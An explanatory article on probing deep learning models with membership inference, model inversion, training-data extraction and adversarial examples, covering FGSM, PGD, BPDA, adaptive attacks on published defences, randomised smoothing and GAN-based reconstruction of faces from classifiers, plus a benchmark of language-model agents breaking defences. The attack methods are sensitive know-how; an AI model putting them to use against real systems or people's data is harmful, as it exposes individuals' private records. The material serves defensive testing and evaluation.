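# Finding and fixing weaknesses in deep learning models with privacy, inversion and adversarial attacks

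## What it means to probe a model, and how success is measured

A deep learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which a computer sets by working through examples. Hospitals, banks and chatbot companies train such models on records about people and then let outsiders use them, through a website or a programming interface, or by publishing the weights. Anyone who can use a model can also try to learn whose records went into it, reconstruct those records, or find inputs that make it fail. A probe is a planned set of queries or computations for finding such weaknesses, and the model under examination is the target model. Most papers call a probe an "attack", even when the model's own developers run it. Developers have good reason to attack their own models, because if they find a leak before release, they can still change the training or the interface and then attack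 again.

MIT's lecture notes *Data Privacy and Security* describe a hospital that trains a model on its patients' records to predict who will need intensive care, then posts the model online for other hospitals to download. The hospital's security goal might be that nobody can tell from the model whether a particular patient was in the training data. This goal needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can and cannot do. Here the attacker has the whole model, some comparable medical data from other institutions and a rough idea of the patients' ages, but has not broken into the hospital's servers.

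### Loss, confidence and gradient

The training data in this example is a table of past patients. Each record holds measurements, such as age and blood pressure, and a label showing whether the patient ended up in intensive care.

Given a new patient's measurements, the model outputs a probability for each label, called its confidence in that label. The loss is a penalty that is small when the model's confidence in the true label is high. For classifiers it is usually the negative logarithm of that confidence, so a confidence of 0.9 in the true label gives a loss of about 0.1, and a confidence of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3.

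Training is a search for weights that make the average loss on the training data low. As Rigaki and Garcia (2020), in *A Survey of Privacy Attacks in Machine Learning*, explain, the training data stands in for the whole population, which nobody has. The search relies on the gradient, a list that gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The computer moves each weight a small step the other way, then repeats this on batch after batch of records. With θ for the weights, η for the step size and ℓ for the loss, one step is

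$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell .$$

Training lowers the loss on the records in the table, so an unusually low loss suggests that a record was there. An attacker can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeping the weights fixed. This gradient shows which changes to a patient's measurements would raise or lower the loss, and both model inversion and adversarial examples can use it.

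### Black-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an attacker sends inputs and sees only the outputs, as a customer of a cloud service does. White-box access adds the weights and gradients. The hospital gave everyone white-box access when it posted the file.

Many real situations fall between white-box and black-box access. For example, an attacker may know a model's architecture from a published paper but not have its weights. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls such attacks grey-box in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its definition of white-box is also wider than the usual one because it includes knowledge of the training data. An attacker with that knowledge would have no need for a membership test, which checks whether a record was in the training data. Black-box access also varies, since some services return the full set of probabilities and others return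 only the most likely label.

NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical, but testers also study white-box attacks because these show how a system holds up against the worst-case adversary. A hospital that probes its model only through a web form learns little about what someone with the model file could do.

### Four questions

In membership inference, the attacker already has the patient's record and wants to know whether the hospital trained on it. Membership alone can be sensitive. The MIT notes give the example of a model trained only on people with HIV, where membership discloses the diagnosis. The simplest attack, from *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017), computes the model's loss on the record and classifies the record as a member if the loss is below a threshold. Stronger attacks use reference models, which the attacker trains with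 and without the record to see what loss to expect in each case.

Researchers test membership inference attacks with a game. A referee trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training data or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker has to say which it is. Yeom and colleagues use the same population for both so that the attacker can gain an advantage only from the model. If the training records all came from 2019 patients and the fresh ones all came from 2024 patients, an attacker could win by looking at the dates.

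Model inversion tries to recover what the training data looked like. The attacker starts from one of the model's outputs, such as "needs intensive care", and searches for inputs that produce it with high confidence. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as aggregate details of a class rather than individual training examples. For the hospital's classifier, that would be a composite of a very sick patient, which reveals little private information, but when each class is a single person, the composite describes that person.

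Training data extraction means getting a model to output examples it was trained on. This requires a generative model, one that produces text or images, so it doesn't apply to a classifier that returns two probabilities. If the hospital also trained a model to draft discharge letters, extraction would mean getting it to print a real patient's letter word for word.

An adversarial example tests whether a small change to the input can make the model fail. It might be a patient record with one or two values changed slightly, so that the model rates a dying patient as low-risk. This attack doesn't leak any patient's data. NIST classifies it as an integrity violation and the other probes as privacy compromises.

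Privacy probes can build on one another. Wang and Luan (2026) point out in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* that extraction can reduce to membership inference. The attacker has the model generate a lot of text, then keeps the passages that a membership test flags.

### Why models memorise

An obvious possible cause of membership leakage is overfitting, which Yeom and colleagues define as the gap between a model's average loss on fresh records and its average loss on the training records. They proved that overfitting is enough to make membership inference possible, but not necessary. To prove the second point, they constructed a tampered training procedure whose models overfit barely more than those trained without tampering, yet reveal exactly which records were used in training. Because the construction needs a malicious trainer, it provides little evidence about how ordinary models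 leak, but it does show that a small gap does not guarantee privacy.

Textbooks long treated memorising as the opposite of learning, and on that view better training should get rid of it. In practice accurate models memorise heavily. Networks can fit labels that have nothing to do with the images, a capacity that *Memorization in image classification* (2026) still attributes to modern networks. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, offered an explanation, starting from a definition. For a training procedure $A$, a dataset $S$ and its $i$-th record, with measurements $x_i$ and label $y_i$,

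$$\operatorname{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

The formula compares how often many models $h$ trained with the record and many trained without it get the record's label right. A value near 1 means that the models get the label right only if they trained on that record.

Suppose one patient in the hospital's table had a rare metabolic disorder, looked fine on every measurement, and collapsed the next day. Nothing in the other records predicts this. The record may be a fluke or a typing error, or the patient may belong to a small group whose other members will come to the hospital later. We can't tell which from one example, so the best policy is to fit the record either way. Fitting a fluke does little harm because hardly any future patient will resemble it, while fitting the only example from a real group improves predictions for the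 whole group.

How much this matters depends on how many such groups there are. Feldman argues that real data has a long tail, meaning many small groups that together make up a large share of cases. In his numerical example, 50,000 samples are drawn from 50,000 possible groups, and each group's frequency is proportional to one over its rank. About 17% of the samples are then the only one from their group, and a learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate of around 15%.

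That theorem concerns a simplified setting. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested for the effect in real image collections, training thousands of models on random 70% subsets to estimate the memorisation score of every image. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random, which is a modest difference. A narrower experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, is more convincing. Feldman and Zhang retrained models without the memorised training images that had each strongly affected particular test images. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of that loss came from the affected test images, on which accuracy fell from 72% to 45%.

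Some of the benefit of memorisation is an artefact, because the most influential training images were mostly near-duplicates of test images. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) nevertheless extends the theory. It shows that, in a linear model, features that appear only once in training can help the model predict correctly on new combinations of them, and it reports similar behaviour in small networks that add handwritten digits.

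Feldman's argument is about memorising labels, which a model can do without storing a copy of the record. The argument is still troubling for privacy because, if he is right, a model must memorise some labels to be accurate on rare cases, and a hospital that suppresses this memorisation will lose the most accuracy on its most unusual patients.

### Counting hits and false alarms

A membership attack scores each candidate record and flags those above a threshold as members. The true-positive rate is the share of members it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. It equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.

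Neither rate answers what a patient would ask, which is how likely an accusation is to be true. That is the attack's precision, and it depends on how many of the candidates were members to begin with. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, write it, with γ for the number of non-members per member, as

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{TPR}+\gamma\cdot\text{FPR}} .$$

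Suppose an attack on the hospital's model has a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and the attacker runs it on 10,000 people.

| Members among the 10,000 | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (half) | 250 | 50 | 83% |
| 100 (one in a hundred) | 5 | 99 | 5% |

Both rows use the same attack. Most experiments use the even split in the top row, which Jayaraman and colleagues consider unrealistic. In their example, the members are the patients a hospital admitted during an epidemic, and the non-members are everyone else in the city. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise the precision in the bottom row from 5% to about a third.

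An attack can still be harmful when most candidates are non-members. On shopping records with ten non-members for every member, the best attack that Jayaraman and colleagues built reached an average precision of 97.5% at its most favourable setting, against a badly overfitted model. An attacker may also start with better odds than one in a hundred because they already know something about the person, such as having seen an ambulance arrive.

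Averages over all records can badly misrepresent privacy risk. Carlini and colleagues ran the simple loss attack on an image classifier, with equal numbers of members and non-members, and it was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should be most reliable at identifying members, it was right only 48% of the time, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it identified no members. Its accuracy came from recognising non-members. An attack that exposes one user in a thousand with certainty and guesses about everyone else would have an AUC of only about 0.51, yet it would be far more dangerous to privacy than the loss attack. Researchers now tend to report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. *LeakBoost* (2026), a paper on a newer attack, does this and gives AUC only as a supplement.

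That figure is still an average over members. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) used 20,000 models trained on random halves of an image collection to measure the risk to each image. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 4% of members overall, but it identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or atypical, much as one would expect from Feldman's argument.

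### What a failed attack shows

If an attack beats guessing in a fair version of the game, the model leaks, and no later experiment can change that. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the model is secure, because a secure model must resist every attack the threat model allows, and a tester can try only some of them. Suppose the hospital puts its model behind a web form that scrambles the probabilities but still returns the correct winning label. An attack that reads the probabilities will fail, but one that uses only the labels may still work, because scrambling the probabilities doesn't change what the model has memorised.

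Aerni and colleagues re-tested five defences using adaptive attacks, which are redesigned for each defence, and aimed them at the most exposed records. They found that earlier evaluations had understated the leakage about tenfold. Evaluations of defences against model inversion have also understated leakage. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), simple changes to how the attack searches raised the measured leakage of leading defences by factors of 1.16 to 6.59 on a collection of face images.

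In the European Union, the strength of the attacks used to test a model can matter legally, because data protection law does not cover an anonymous model. The European Data Protection Board (2024), in an opinion on AI models, lists resistance to state-of-the-art attacks among the evidence a developer may document to support a claim of anonymity. Slides from the EDPB's secretariat (2025) name membership inference, model inversion and regurgitation of training data among the attacks to test. A hospital that had tried only the simple loss attack would have little evidence that its model was anonymous. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much any one record can change the trained model, and this limit also applies to attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

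## Image classifiers: how defences against adversarial examples were tested and broken

Image classifiers have the longest record of defences that passed their designers' own tests and then failed against better attacks. An attacker starts with a photograph that the model labels correctly and looks for a nearly identical image that the model labels wrongly.

Most researchers count two images as "nearly identical" if no pixel value differs by more than a limit called ε (an ℓ∞ bound). Others limit the straight-line distance between the two images (an ℓ2 bound), which lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Researchers usually test defences on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255, so each red, green or blue value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can shift by at most 8. Most people would not notice this change. Nearly all the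 defences in this history were claimed to hold against an attacker with white-box access.

### Following the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the full ε in that direction:

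$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)$$

For example, a linear classifier might take images with four pixels, each between 0 and 1. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results to get a score z. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog", and the confidence in "cat" is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The attacker has a picture of a cat, and ε is 0.1.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Score |
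|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | −3 | 1 | −2 | |
| Original image | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Gradient of the loss | −0.76 | 1.13 | −0.38 | 0.76 | |
| Change | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| Attacked image | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

Confidence in "cat" drops from 62% to 43%, so the label flips. The score fell by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, 0.1 × 8, and that sum grows with the number of pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so even if each weight has an absolute value of only 0.01, an adversarial change of 8/255 per value moves the score by almost 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.02.

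For a linear model with two classes, no attack within the limit does more damage than FGSM. When Goodfellow and colleagues ran it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They used a large ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, though people can still read digits changed this much. The attack also worked on deep networks, which they took as evidence that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found that networks behave less linearly along the FGSM direction than along a random one, which makes that explanation look doubtful.

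If the network bends, the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide a short distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x^t))\right)$$

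where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which pulls any pixel that has moved more than ε back to the limit. In the four-pixel example with α = 0.04, each pixel has moved by 0.04 after one step and 0.08 after two. The third step would take it to 0.12, and the projection cuts that to 0.1. PGD ends up exactly where FGSM did, because the signs of a linear model's gradient never change. On a deep network they can change at every step, and the path turns.

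The attacker usually starts from a random point within the limit and may restart many times. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

### Defences that spoiled the gradient

FGSM and PGD rely on a model's gradient to find adversarial examples. A defence can therefore block both attacks by making the gradient useless, or "obfuscated", even though the adversarial examples still exist. Many designers did this without realising it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that were claimed to have white-box robustness but had no mathematical proof of it. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye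 and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and their claims held.

Some of the seven contained a step with no usable derivative, such as JPEG compression. Against these, the attacker runs the real step when computing the model's output but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Other defences transformed the image at random before classifying it, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. A few passed the image through such a long chain of computations that the gradient became too small or too large to use. BPDA can also defeat these by skipping the chain when computing the gradient.

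One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The code stays the same until the pixel value crosses the next tenth, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The designers therefore wrote their own attack, which searched over the codes, and trained the network to resist it. They reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ε of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the output and a smooth ramp to compute the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

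In the original paper on thermometer encoding, adversarial examples made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, which was lower than under the white-box attack. This was a sign that the white-box attack was not working properly, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of a faulty attack, such as a one-step attack that beats a many-step one, or an attack that still fails when there is no limit on distortion. An attacker with no limit could turn every picture the same grey, and no classifier should be able to tell the pictures apart after that.

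### Adapting the attack to the defence

Athalye and colleagues urged designers to test their defences against adaptive attacks, which are built after the defence is complete by someone who knows how it works and is restricted only by the threat model. Hardly any defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences and broke them all. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how often defences fail in general. Still, every defence had passed peer review, and most had withstood some adaptive test by their own designers. The designers often made the mistake of reusing an attack adapted to an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

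One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to spoil the gradient. Each layer of a network outputs a long list of numbers, and this defence keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which numbers are kept, and the output jumps. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss along a line leading away from an image and saw plateaus with abrupt jumps between them, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. The gradient measures only the slope of the current plateau, but a normal PGD step crosses many jumps, so the loss after the step may be higher or lower than before. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD, the loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

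The designers had reported 50.0% accuracy at ε = 8/255 for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues computed the gradient at 20,000 randomly shifted copies of each image and averaged the results, which cancelled out the erratic local slopes and left a general direction. After 100 steps using these averaged gradients, accuracy was 0.16%. The same kind of network with adversarial training alone would have stayed far more accurate under attack, so the added defence had made it weaker.

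Other defences required the attacker to change the attack's objective. *The Odds are Odd*, another of the thirteen, tried to detect adversarial images by adding random noise and checking whether the model's scores for the classes shifted unusually. Images made with PGD stand out under this check because PGD makes the model extremely confident in the wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The paper had reported catching 71% of attacks. The final version of the new attack also averaged over the noise, and the detector caught none of the altered images, while the classifier got every one wrong.

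No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has lasted. Goodfellow and colleagues had already mixed FGSM images into training, but Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger values of ε, networks trained this way learn to handle the narrow set of images FGSM produces and still fail against PGD. They trained on PGD images instead and stated the goal as

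$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}\; \ell(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the change δ within the allowed set S that most raises the loss on image x with label y. The outer minimum is ordinary training of the weights θ, except that the loss is computed on the attacked images. For each batch, the training procedure runs PGD against the current weights and then updates them using the resulting images. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps, so each update took roughly eight gradient computations instead of one.

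Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on clean images. The paper's CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of them correctly after normal training but 87.3% after adversarial training, so its error rate more than doubled. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the adversarially trained network was right on 45.8% of images.

The linear classifier gives some idea of why. Suppose a pixel is slightly brighter, on average, in images of cats than in images of dogs. A normal classifier gives that pixel some weight and gains a little accuracy. But if the difference is smaller than 2ε, an attacker can reverse it by darkening the cats and brightening the dogs. Adversarial training then pushes the weight towards zero, and the classifier loses a clue that was useful on unaltered images. Deep networks are more complicated, but they also need extra capacity for adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues found that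 small networks trained against PGD could end up giving every image the same label.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the accuracy of 186 published robust models with that of normally trained models of the same or a similar architecture. On clean images, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points, though that figure is based on just ten models, and the CIFAR-10 gap hardly changes.

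Training against small changes to every pixel gives limited protection against other kinds of change, and adversarial training can affect how much a model reveals about its training data. Adversarial training also remains a heuristic defence, because there may be an adversarial example near an image even if PGD finds none.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does come with a proof. The method takes any classifier f, adds random noise to many copies of an image, has f classify each copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ. Suppose f gives the most common answer with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change to the image with an ℓ2 length below

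$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the smoothed answer. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.

If σ = 0.5 and f labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog", the certified radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the image, and an attacker who changes the image by a distance r shifts the whole cloud by r. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For this f, the share of "cat" labels falls to Φ(1.28 − r/0.5), where Φ turns standard deviations back into a probability. The share reaches one half at r = 0.64, and beyond that "dog" can become the majority label. Any other f that starts with 90% "cat" labels keeps at least as large a share after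 the same shift, so the proof needs no assumptions about the network.

In practice nobody can compute the two probabilities exactly, so the defender estimates them from a sample of noisy copies, using a cautious lower bound for $p_A$. The certificate therefore holds with high probability rather than with certainty. Sampling also makes classification much slower.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues obtained these results, where certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with a radius at least as large as the one stated:

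| Noise σ | Accuracy on clean images | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise allows larger certified radii but makes the images harder to recognise. The radii are also small. A radius of 0.64 covers a change of about 5 levels out of 255 in each of 1,000 colour values. The usual ImageNet attack can change all 150,000 or so values by 4 levels each, for a total ℓ2 length of about 6.1, nearly ten times that radius. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), certified radii are typically smaller than changes people cannot see. The same paper finds that adversarial training scales poorly to larger models, and that no defence yet scales well while providing both provable guarantees and practical robustness.

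### AutoAttack and RobustBench

By 2020, defence papers were using different attack settings, which made their results hard to compare. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can expose some defences that only make gradients less useful to an attacker. An image counts as robust only if the model labels it correctly under all four attacks.

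*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It also records a lower score for a model if someone finds a stronger attack on it. In 2026 the top model for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 is still one from 2024, a very large network trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. It correctly classifies 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% of attacked ones. On CIFAR-100 the best robust accuracy is 42.66%. Adversarial training has achieved a lot, since a normally trained network scores 0.0% under attack on CIFAR-10, but even the best model fails on about a quarter of CIFAR-10's tiny images after changes that people would barely see.

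The leaderboard also contains good evidence that adversarial training's robustness is real. Mądry and colleagues reported a score of 45.8% for their 2017 method, and after years of better attacks it still scores 44.04% under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack is still a fixed test, and it overstates the robustness of some models. MeanSparse, the runner-up for CIFAR-10, would rank first with its AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but an attack using BPDA, the 2018 technique for steps without a usable derivative, lowers its score to 73.10%. Another model drops from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attacker reuses adversarial images made on the network from which the model was built. A version of k-Winners-Take-All scores 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% under a stronger attack. An AutoAttack score is best read as an upper limit on a model's robustness, and this limit is least reliable for unusual designs.

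*Auto-ART* (2026) describes an automated testing framework whose check for spoiled gradients flagged 11 of 12 setups known to have them. With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 100%. After such a warning, the tester knows not to trust the score, but someone still has to devise an attack that gets through the defence.

### AI agents as attackers

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could devise such attacks. An agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to return the images altered within the usual limits. It succeeded if the defence's accuracy fell below half its normal level. The benchmark has 51 implementations of published defences and 24 tidier ones from a self-study course.

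The agent had to work through the same stages as a human expert: get the model running, make it differentiable, try FGSM and then extend that to PGD. The best agent on the published code used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It got 31 of the 51 defences running and made 22 of them differentiable. FGSM worked on 13, and the full attack broke 11 of the 51, a success rate of about 21%. On the course exercises, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, breaking 18 of 24.

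Many of the failures had little to do with adversarial examples. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Other failures support the 2020 view that adapting an attack takes insight. When an agent reached the last stage and the gradient still pointed the wrong way, the agent never worked out how to correct the gradient.

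The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so a designer could easily afford to run an agent like this before publishing. Carlini and colleagues caution that a success in the benchmark does not prove a defence broken, since the benchmark may have used simplified versions of the defences or poor settings. A later combination of several agents raised the success rate to 37% on the published defences and 87% on the exercises. Those agents used models from 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since, so today's agents can probably break more.

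## Face recognition: reconstructing a person from a classifier

A face recogniser is a classifier with one class per person. A thief who copies the recogniser that controls the doors of a secure building gets numbered classes, with no photographs and perhaps no names. The thief can still use model inversion to reconstruct a face from one of those classes, then look for the person it belongs to.

### From a drug dose to a face

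The first model inversion attack recovered patients' genes using a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of variants in two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Researchers publish models that predict the dose from a patient's genes, age, height, weight and other details, but often keep the patients' records private. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) trained such a model on 2,644 patients, then asked whether someone who had the model, a patient's background details and the patient's eventual dose could work out which variants the patient had.

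VKORC1 comes in three combinations. The attacker fills in the patient's record with each of them in turn, runs the model, and scores the combination v by

$$\text{score}(v)=p(v)\cdot\Pr\left[\text{error}=y-f(v,x)\right]$$

where x is what the attacker knows about the patient, f(v, x) is the dose the model predicts, y is the dose the patient really takes, and p(v) is how common the combination is. Suppose the model predicts 42, 32 and 22 mg a week for the three combinations, its errors have a standard deviation of 8 mg, and the patient takes 24 mg. If 36%, 34% and 30% of people have the respective combinations, the third comes out as about 55% likely, although it is the rarest.

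On the real data, the attack correctly predicted the VKORC1 combination for up to 58% of patients, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common one. A model trained on the patient records specifically to predict the gene was only about 5 percentage points more accurate. For CYP2C9, neither method did better than always guessing the most common combination.

Most of what the attacker learned was the medical relationship between VKORC1 and warfarin, rather than leaked training data. The attack also worked on 853 patients the model had never seen, with accuracy only about 3 points lower, so a patient who stayed out of the study would have been nearly as exposed. Differential privacy blocked the attack at strong settings, but in simulated clinical trials the noisier doses raised the risk of death and other bad outcomes by up to 26% compared with the fixed starting dose that doctors normally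 use.

In a follow-up, *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) found a leak that did depend on a person being in the training data. They attacked decision trees trained on lifestyle surveys. An online service had published the trees along with the number of respondents who followed each branch. The attack used these counts to infer which respondents had admitted cheating on a partner. It found only 21% of them but produced no false positives, and it was much less precise for people outside the training data.

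The same paper moved on to faces. Trying every possible value works for a gene with three combinations, but not for a photograph with about 10,000 pixels. The attacker instead starts from a blank image and follows the gradient of the model's confidence in the chosen person, c:

$$x \leftarrow x + \lambda\,\nabla_x f_c(x)$$

where λ is the step size. Fredrikson and colleagues trained three small networks on 40 people, with seven greyscale photographs of each. They showed the reconstructions to paid online workers next to five real faces and asked them to pick out the person or answer that the person was not there. For the simplest network, the workers answered correctly 75% of the time, and when the person was in the line-up they chose the right face in up to 87% of cases. Random guessing would have scored under 20%. The two networks with hidden layers gave fainter or blurrier faces, though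 workers still did at least twice as well as chance.

With white-box access, the attack on the simplest network took 1.4 seconds. An attacker who sees only confidence scores has to estimate the gradient by nudging one pixel at a time, which takes around 20,000 queries per step. The attack was still quick on the simplest network but would have taken 50 to 80 days on either of the others. Rounding the confidence scores made the attack much less effective, but Fredrikson and colleagues noted that they had not tried adapting it to rounded scores. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla, Chen and colleagues, 2022) later presented an attack that needs no confidence scores. It checks which labels the model gives at points on a sphere around the current guess, and uses these to move towards the middle of the region that the model labels as the target. Kahla, Chen and colleagues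 reported results comparable to those of a white-box attack, so hiding the scores gives little lasting protection.

### Searching an image generator

Gradient ascent on individual pixels fails on modern deep networks because the search usually ends at an image that looks like noise but that the network assigns to a particular person with near-total confidence. Work on adversarial examples shows that many such images exist. *The Secret Revealer* (2020) avoided this problem by searching only among images that look like faces.

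To reconstruct a face from the classifier, the attacker uses a generative adversarial network (GAN). The GAN's generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. A discriminator learns to tell these images from real ones, and the generator trains until the discriminator classifies its images as real. After training, almost any latent vector produces a plausible face, and small changes to the vector change the face smoothly. The attacker then adjusts the latent vector instead of the pixels.

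*Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) turned this into what became the standard attack for high-resolution images. It assumes that the attacker has white-box access to the target model, which might come from a leak, a hack or a dishonest cloud provider, but knows nothing about the people in the training data. The attacker can use a public generator already trained on other people's faces, and can reuse it to attack many models.

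The attacker first draws about 2,000 random latent vectors, turns them into faces, and runs each face and its mirror image through the target model. The 200 that the model already finds most like the chosen person become starting points. From each of them the attacker solves

$$\min_{w}\; \mathcal{L}\big(M(T(G(w))),\,c\big)$$

where G turns the latent vector w into a face, T crops it at random and resizes it, M is the target model, and the loss 𝓛 is small when M assigns the result to person c. The gradient passes back through the target and the generator to w, and after each small step the face looks a little more like the target's idea of that person. The random cropping makes it harder for the search to end on a picture that works only because of some exact arrangement of pixels.

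The usual loss for classifiers works poorly for this search because its gradient shrinks as confidence rises. Its derivative with respect to the model's raw score for person c equals the confidence minus one. This is −0.5 at 50% confidence but only −0.01 at 99%, so the face almost stops changing once confidence is high, even if it still looks like the random starting face. Struppek and colleagues instead used the Poincaré loss, which comes from hyperbolic geometry and has a gradient that stays large at high confidence.

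The search ends with 200 faces, nearly all of which get a confidence close to 100%, though some look nothing like the person. The attacker crops each face at random 100 times and keeps the 50 faces whose average confidence stays highest. In one example, cropping lowered the confidence for three misleading faces from almost 100% to almost zero.

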